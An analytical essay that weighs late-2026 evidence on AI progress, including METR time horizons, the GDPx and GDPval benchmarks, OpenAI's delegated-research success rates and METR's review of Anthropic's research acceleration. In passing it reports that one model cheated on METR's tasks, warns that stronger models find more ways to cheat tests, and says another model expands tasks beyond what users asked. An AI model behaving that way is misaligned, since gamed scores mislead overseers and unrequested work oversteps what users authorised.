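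*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the older series. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to forty hours is an elevenfold increase, or 3.5 doublings. GPT-6 Astra was released 13 months after GPT-5, so each doubling took about 3.7 months.

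The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without METR's standard assumption that the human time for each task is exactly known. This widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that some skilled people fail is harder than the successful people's times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

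The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the slope, but the public data can't be used to test for it. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, it has underestimated the lengths of the longest tasks the most, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

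When METR says a task takes a working week, it means a week for someone who has never seen the project before, whom it compares to a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be much quicker, by as much as ten times on an estimate that Naam mentions, though he argues that the gap between such tests and real work is even larger. At ten times the speed, an insider would finish the newcomer's week of work in four hours. This is close to what OpenAI has experienced. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

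### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's time-horizon tasks up to 2026 were all scored automatically. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Automatic scoring rules out most open-ended tasks and most need for value judgements. The agent also does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and is rarely penalised heavily for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and too unrepresentative.

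His second complaint affects the level of the horizons far more than their growth, if ErnestScribbler's results hold. METR's own results support his first complaint, which is a good reason not to use a horizon to predict how agents will perform in an office. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original time-horizon study, and in follow-up work their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when an automatic test did. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

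The November update therefore included work that a program cannot grade. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

The accounts of the design task are hard to reconcile. The same article says that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and rated those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. Perhaps the bar only requires a competent design, and METR's staff would still not have used any of the results. Research supervisors see many proposals that have no clear flaws but aren't worth carrying out.

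The change over the year is more relevant to general capability. No automatic check can reward a model for designing a good evaluation, so if models improved at it anyway, gains from other training most likely carried over. This evidence is only suggestive, because developers also train models on human preferences, and a move from clearly below a standard to borderline above it is a rough measurement. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

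Case studies of AI research from July 2026 point to the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

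Two rejections are weak evidence about the failure rate, since a system that succeeded three times out of four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. It is more informative that in both studies the agents could build and run what the research needed, yet the people who knew the question best would not accept the outcome. An office that needs only the engineering could use such agents now if someone else chooses the experiments and judges whether the results mean anything.

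### Professional work, with and without the context

OpenAI's GDPval and SemiAnalysis's GDPx both use tasks built from well-paid work with the help of specialists, but their results are almost opposite. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and the chip industry, released GDPx on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO describes how it differs from GDPval.

| | GDPval | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Released | September 2025 | November 2026 |
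| Coverage | 44 occupations | 11 high-value fields |
| What the model receives | A prompt with every detail it needs | A simulated workplace to search |
| Best result | Approached industry experts in quality | Completed 12% of the work |

The finance part of GDPx shows how much harder the second arrangement is. The model works on a mock private equity deal in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. It has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance, and the same was true in law.

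The default time limit is eight hours. Each model gets three attempts at a task, and its score is the average success rate across them, so one success in three earns a third of the credit. The eleven fields count equally and include finance, law, chips, materials, biology, security, trading and software. Zeros in finance and law would not explain the low total, because the best model would still have averaged less than 15% in the other nine fields (12 × 11 / 9 ≈ 14.7).

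The models of November 2026 are much stronger than those of September 2025, but their best result looks far worse, so the drop must come from differences between the tests. Missing context may explain part of it, since SemiAnalysis's main criticism of GDPval is that its prompts supply facts that the model should have to gather itself. The tasks also differ in length, field and grading. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the strongest AI to earn money soonest, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Some of the work in biology or chip design would be hard for a model even if it had every relevant file.

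A tester could separate the causes by running the same private equity deal twice, once with all 2,000 files and once with only the thirty that matter. If the score rose from 0% to 60%, the main difficulty would be finding the facts, and if it stayed near zero, the main difficulty would be the analysis. A score of 0% on its own doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also doesn't mean the work was worthless, since a model that valued the company correctly but overlooked one side agreement might fail the task, as would a model that never opened the accounts.

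Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall on GDPx and led in trading and in chip and hardware design. Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in tasks about models improving themselves. This split is unsurprising among leading models with similar general scores. However, the averages were so low that a few tasks may have decided the order in some fields.

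No model met the employee standard in Hong's test at Epoch AI. The people who set the tasks needed the work done, so the test is closer than GDPval or GDPx to the situation of an employer disappointed by a model. One small organisation's work is not a fair sample of the economy, though research and writing done at a computer should suit language models better than most jobs do.

An employee standard also measures whether work can be sent out as it stands, which is different from how useful it is as a draft. Suppose an assignment takes a person eight hours, and a model's version needs one hour of checking and repair. The model has failed the standard but saved seven hours. If finding the mistakes takes six hours because the reader has to go back to every source, the model saves at most two hours. Two models could therefore fail equally often but save very different amounts of time.

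### Which failures a stronger model would mend

Some of these failures come from the test or the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made METR's measurement unreliable, and Under30CEO reports that safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, lowered some models' GDPx scores in security, biology and alignment. Human graders also make errors. On a subset of GDPval, experts agreed only 71% of the time. If each expert chose between two verdicts and their errors were independent, each would be right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). A model whose work was truly better would then lose nearly a fifth of its comparisons.

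A more capable model won't fix a bad answer key or a careless grader, and it can make the problem worse because it will be better at finding ways to cheat. Testers and developers have to fix these faults. Until they do, low scores will make the need for a stronger model look greater than it is.

Of the failures discussed here, low reliability is the one that stronger models have most clearly reduced. METR's 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate as its 50% horizons, so newer models are more reliable on tasks of a given length. On the curve from the earlier example, a model with a forty-hour horizon completes 77% of ten-hour tasks. Completing 95% would require a horizon of about 300 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that can do this would arrive in ten or eleven months, and a model that completes 99% would arrive in about twenty months. These estimates assume that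 the trend continues and that the curve is accurate far from its middle, and METR has little data on either.

Repeated attempts can substitute for a more capable model only up to a point. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed ones half the time, its average on one attempt would be 50%. With a perfect checker, a second attempt would raise that to 58%, but no number of attempts would take it past 67%, because the tasks it never solved would require a different model, or at least a different harness.

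A stronger model helps mainly when the missing context is written down somewhere. In the private equity deal, the facts are somewhere in the 2,000 files, and a model that searches better and understands more of what it reads should find more of them. Narrower training on such searches or a good index of the files might also help. Other facts aren't in any file. The client may hate pie charts, or everyone in the office may know that last year's figures are wrong in a certain way. A stronger model might ask about these things, but someone still has to tell it, and an employer can already tell the current model.

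Few of the published failures fit neatly into one group. A model that fails to use a crucial file may have searched badly, or it may have opened the file and misjudged its importance.

The evidence on judgement is the most mixed. The improvement in evaluation design over a year suggests that stronger models do get better at it, if slowly, but GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what users want is a reason not to rely on that. thezvi had thought leading models were past this problem, and also complains that Astra expands tasks beyond what anyone asked for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its new models pleasant to work with. A model can evidently get much better at hard problems while getting somewhat worse at judging what is worth doing. This decline may come from post-training, in which case OpenAI could correct it without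 a larger model. For now, thezvi finds Astra most useful when the user can arrange the work so that it needs no wisdom, which in many offices would require the user to do the hardest part of the job first.

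## Measurements from inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies should be better than most people at arranging work to suit a model. They get the strongest models before release, can use a great deal of inference compute, and do most of their work in code and documents that an agent can open. If better use of current models were enough for demanding work, these companies should be among the first to succeed with it.

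### OpenAI's record of delegated research

In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied even more by type of task. In the table, the rates for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's summary.

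| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Agents did almost three times as well at answering questions as at writing inference code. Code is usually easier to test than an answer, so ease of checking can't be the only factor in where agents succeed. Inference code has to fit a large in-house system and run fast, while an answer can be useful even if it is incomplete. Task types may also differ in length, since checking on a training run is often a short job. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research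 infrastructure.

OpenAI had explained its basic method in September, in the first report of this kind. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions with coding agents by outcome. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and excluded those whose real outcome was unknown or uncertain. It updated the method for November, so figures from the two reports aren't strictly comparable, but the March and October rates above both come from the November report.

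Each of these choices can introduce errors. If the classifier passes one failure in ten, a true success rate of 40% will appear as 46%. If agents succeed at 37 tasks out of 100, fail at 43 and have unclear results on 20, excluding the unclear results also gives a rate of 46%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. But for such errors to make a flat success rate appear to double, they would have had to grow a lot between March and October.

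Changes in what researchers delegate are a more serious problem for the trend. The overall rate is an average over kinds of task:

overall success = Σ (share of tasks of each kind × success rate on that kind)

Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and these rates never change. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks researchers give them, and inference coding makes up the rest, overall success will rise from 30% to 47%.

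OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI's September report also gives some reason to think the bias is upward. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but the company singled out technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also giving agents longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. OpenAI could largely resolve this question by recalculating October's average with March's mix of tasks.

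Agents also had more inference compute by October. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. Much of this went to running more agents at once, but if some of it went to longer work per task, part of the improvement came from better elicitation. OpenAI also introduced several stronger models during these months, and nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of better elicitation.

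In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows a person to help, so it is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

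### Where the ideas came from

Choosing what to try is one of the hardest parts of research to verify. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, although models helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

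People are not neutral judges of who deserves credit for their work, and a few interviews about models released eleven weeks apart are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the division of labour between researchers and agents is fairly clear. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. That measure counts tokens, so it probably understates planning, since a decision to abandon a month's work can take one sentence. Researchers interviewed for the November report said that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before scaling it up. One had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

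### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that this kind of record contradicts the best-known charts of AI progress. He puts agents' 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research work and about nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

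Naam estimates current models' 80% horizons on METR's benchmark from their ECI scores, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its horizon on real work, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its horizon on real work. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, are more than 100 times as long as the real-work figures.

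The extrapolation is not the main weakness, because even the four hours that METR's chart showed for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

The gaps depend much more on whose working time is used. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, and those researchers are ten times as fast as the newcomers timed by METR, the gaps shrink to about 3.3 and 4.1. OpenAI defines task length only as the estimated time "a human" would take, without saying whether that person is an insider. If the classifier estimated times for an outsider, the correction should be smaller or zero.

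Some requests are also too vague to complete, or fail because a tool breaks. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it can't exceed 80%, however short the tasks are. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for impossible requests, and it is the only figure he describes as adjusted. He says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

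The choice of 80% makes a large difference too. One can draw METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups:

| Estimated task length | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed half the time | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| Completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

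These estimates are rough, especially the bottom row, which extends the curve far below two hours. Naam worked from OpenAI's monthly data and adjusted the result, so the match with his 16 minutes is partly luck. But the table suggests why people can disagree about the same record. At a 50% success rate, task length doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's recent trend. At 80% it hardly grew, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark would predict.

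The gap in level is also smaller at 50% reliability. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is 18 times the October estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes. If an insider is ten times faster, the remaining gap is less than a factor of two. Most of Naam's remaining discrepancy therefore concerns reliability on short tasks.

That unreliability has several possible causes. Tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty, as the range from 79% to 25% suggests, and this flattens the curve. Impossible requests shorten the 80% length more than the 50% length. On October's curve, if one request in ten were impossible, the 80% length would be almost three times shorter and the 50% length only 1.4 times shorter. Selection may also contribute, because researchers can often do a five-minute job faster than they can explain it, so the short jobs they do hand over may be unusually awkward.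 If these explanations are right, a stronger model would help with some of the failures, and clearer instructions or better tools would help with others.

Naam concedes that METR knew its tasks were cleaner than real work and that *AI 2027* said real tasks might take AI longer to master. His criticism is strongest against people who treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can safely hand to a model. It is much weaker as evidence that models have nearly stopped improving, because success on the longer tasks at OpenAI more than doubled in seven months.

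### The speed-up at Anthropic

The other main internal record measures the pace of progress rather than success at daily work. Anthropic gave METR access to its data from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR judged more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

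The estimate is higher than earlier ones because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR had data on three internal models whose training ended between July and October. These points matter a great deal to the result. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, admits, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.)

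The data points also allow a less dramatic reading. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. In the spring, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump might be temporary if Mythos Preview had simply used more training compute than the trend would predict. It also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal tests, in which case the scores would exaggerate the gain.

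The rates at different companies can be compared only roughly, because the companies use different sets of tests and a point may not mean the same thing in each. dprkay takes METR's recent trend line for Anthropic as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the speed-up. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's public version since late 2024. Anthropic seems to have gone from the usual pace to about twice that, while OpenAI has stayed close to the public trend. Naam points out that Anthropic was behind in the public record, so much of its apparent acceleration was catching up.

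METR had unusually good access. By its account, which thezvi quotes, it saw scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, surveys, and records of autonomous AI work. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially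 sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Fast progress appeals to investors, but it also supports the chief executive's call for the industry to slow down, so it isn't obvious which finding would have suited the company.

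### AI assistance or more spending

METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR calls the share very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

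The strongest support for this view is that METR is confident in ruling out one obvious alternative, that training compute started growing faster. Steady growth in compute can produce steady progress, but it can't easily explain why progress sped up.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano put more weight on inputs. According to Naam's summary of their work, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it remains unclear how much came from AI. This may conflict with METR's account less than it seems to, because a company can spend more on experiments, staff, data and running AI agents while its training compute grows at the old rate. If Anthropic pays for a million hours of agent work, an economist can correctly count the bill as an input, and METR can correctly count the work as AI assistance. To separate the explanations, researchers would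 need to know what the same money would have achieved if Anthropic had spent it on people and experiments instead.

Staff surveys provide little evidence of how much AI raises productivity. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey by Anthropic in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain would mean the company was indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely.

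A large gain on some tasks can still coexist with a much smaller gain overall. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work s times and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of the work becomes 12 times faster (f = 0.5, s = 12), the overall speed-up is 1.85. The one-half is an invented figure, but it shows how an engineer could truthfully report a twelvefold gain while the company as a whole works less than twice as fast as before.

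OpenAI asked a better question when it asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that six people with agents are worth ten without them, a gain of about 67%. The compute answer implies a gain of about 43%. The trades were hypothetical and the respondents work at another company, but the implied gains are much closer to METR's estimate than to a factor of 12.

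Anthropic also publishes a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The company put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising and Anthropic's own models making the ratings. The share can rise without AI replacing anyone. If people lead 100 projects and Claude takes on 35 that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude leads 26% of the total. Whether this speeds up progress depends on how valuable those 35 projects are. METR's interviewees said that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

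Other company figures have similar limits. Anthropic's engineers were each merging about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company also says Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That would be important evidence of progress on vague assignments, but Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures.

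### Whether the pace can continue

METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. For outsiders, the finding supports little more than not assuming that gains are about to run out.

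OpenAI's September report describes a bottleneck that appears gradually. As agents take over the easier parts of research, people spend more of their time on the parts that are hardest to automate, and those parts limit the pace. In the formula above, if f stays at one half, even infinitely fast agents can only double the overall speed. To go faster than that, agents would have to take on more kinds of work, and so far they are weakest at research judgement.

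### Fast progress and short horizons

METR warns that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate progress. The early growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the later one look faster. But METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, also includes evidence that the index has at times understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

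An index can rise quickly while horizons remain short, because it measures the rate of improvement rather than how much useful work a model can do. An agent whose horizon grows from one minute to ten in a year has improved very fast but is still not much use for a day's work. But a low starting point can't fully explain OpenAI's results. If horizons double with every five points, seven months of growth on OpenAI's internal index should have lengthened them almost fourfold. The estimated length of tasks completed with 50% reliability grew 2.6-fold, and the length at 80% reliability grew only 1.3-fold. Part of the improvement on tests therefore did not make the models more reliable on the work researchers delegated.

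Agents that fail often can nonetheless speed up research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time. If the researcher does the task personally whenever the agent fails, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, which is about one and a half times as fast. The gain disappears if explaining and checking together take longer than about 80 minutes, and it would turn into a serious loss if the researcher failed to notice a bad result and built on it.

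An employer whose work is harder to check would gain less from the same agent, but might not need a stronger model. OpenAI could test this by sampling short tasks that its agents failed, having the researchers rewrite the vague requests, and running the same agents again. If most of the tasks then succeeded, better instructions would be enough for them. If few did, the main problem would be the models or their tools, and the company could test the tools separately by giving the same tasks to a stronger model.

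## Forecasts and arguments about what is still missing

Without a test like that, people who know the same evidence disagree about what the models lack. Some expect ordinary progress to fix the remaining failures. Others think the models need a different design, expect progress to slow before then, or believe most of the unfinished work is outside the models.

### Present methods will be enough

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such an AI could still fail at some programming tasks, as long as losing it would hurt the company more than losing the engineers.

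Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group shortened its forecasts slightly in the summer and again in November. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

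Forecasts like these assume that training on work a program can check will keep improving models at work no program can check, and that models will take over much of the research that produces their successors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes perhaps the best current case for both assumptions in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles mathematics in that a program can check many of its results.

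Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measuring the loss on text withheld from training, the number of open mathematics problems solved, or how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods invented for narrow purposes have often turned out to be general. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code.

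Wu also doubted that AI could produce the training data. In response, Patel cites a study he funded, in which Princeton student Jerry Han compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

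This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for office work, because grading a model's contracts requires someone to know what makes a contract good, and filtering text doesn't. A lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model has this kind of judgement, as users of GPT-6.2 Astra have found.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports Patel's side. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3, so Greenblatt may have been roughly right. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and found nearly full automation by the end of 2027 plausible. His extrapolation has the same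 weaknesses as Anthropic's figures.

METR's evaluation-design task could show whether this optimism is misplaced. At the recent rate, models' time horizons will grow about tenfold in a year. If the models' evaluation designs are still only borderline acceptable by then, it will be hard to argue that practice at checkable work improves judgement.

### The models need new ideas

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks training language models further will not be enough. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his start-up, AMI. A world model learns how its surroundings behave so it can predict the results of an action before taking it.

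LeCun restated his view on 22 November, after Elon Musk greeted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence. In a reply quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun wrote that there are still no level-5 autonomous cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data.

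One billion hours of practice is 50 million times as much as 20 hours. Another user objected that the teenager also had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours, which cuts the ratio to about 10,000, but people still seem to learn far more from each hour.

Models' need for extra practice matters more in some jobs than in others. A company can justify giving a model 10,000 times as much practice as a person needs if millions of copies then use the skill. It can't give a model that much practice at the habits of a single office, because the office doesn't produce enough examples.

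For a year and a half, Patel has argued that this inability to learn on the job limits what models can do. A human video editor improves over several months by seeing which cuts the host rejects. A model's weights normally stay the same between sessions, so the model keeps only the notes its harness has saved. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told him in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away, partly because models could not retain what people told them.

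Patel has changed his mind about how soon someone will find the missing ability, and he now expects AI systems that are good at AI research to find it. He is therefore closer to LeCun about what current models lack, but closer to the AI Futures Project about when they will get it. Whether he is right depends largely on whether researchers can turn learning on the job into a measurable target. Mastering an unfamiliar video game might be one such target, but games have explicit scores, while a podcast host may be unable to specify what he wants before seeing the work.

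Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but still denies that it brings general AI closer. Alpöge guided the work, which relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or thousands of people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have.

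Some of his other points are weaker. He calls the result inelegant at 250,000 pages, but that was the length of the failed prose explanation, not of the proof. He also compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and did not lead to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, while other versions of Claude write software and draft reports, perhaps badly, without anyone having to build a new machine for each task.

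Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, has made two predictions that would test whether AI needs new ideas. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If ordinary language models with more training did both, LeCun's position would be much harder to defend. A model that learned one office's habits as fast as a new employee, using only saved notes, would be equally strong evidence against Patel's claim that something basic is missing.

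### Progress will slow down

Toby Ord and Ramez Naam emphasise the resources that further progress will require. Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields poor returns. In a September essay, Naam noted that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

If experiments grow as a power of tokens, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.1 (ln 1.6 / ln 124). Doubling the number of experiments would then take over a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments doesn't measure how much researchers learned. Agents might have helped them choose better experiments, or a shortage of chips might have limited how many they could run.

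Naam tentatively estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. He argues that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee runaway progress, because each further improvement could be harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises a similar argument by Garicano and Imas. They accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has taken more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

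This view is compatible with the acceleration so far. The speed-up that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found on three of four measures came from reasoning models. If reasoning was a one-off gain, Ord and Naam would expect fast progress followed by slower progress. The speed-up does undermine one of Naam's premises in September, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, and he has since acknowledged that Anthropic sped up.

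Naam also points out that exponential growth quickly closes large gaps, since even a hundredfold difference takes only about seven doublings. At the pace reported for METR's horizons, a doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about two years. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew about 1.3-fold in seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about ten years. Much of the disagreement over timing is therefore about which rate to trust.

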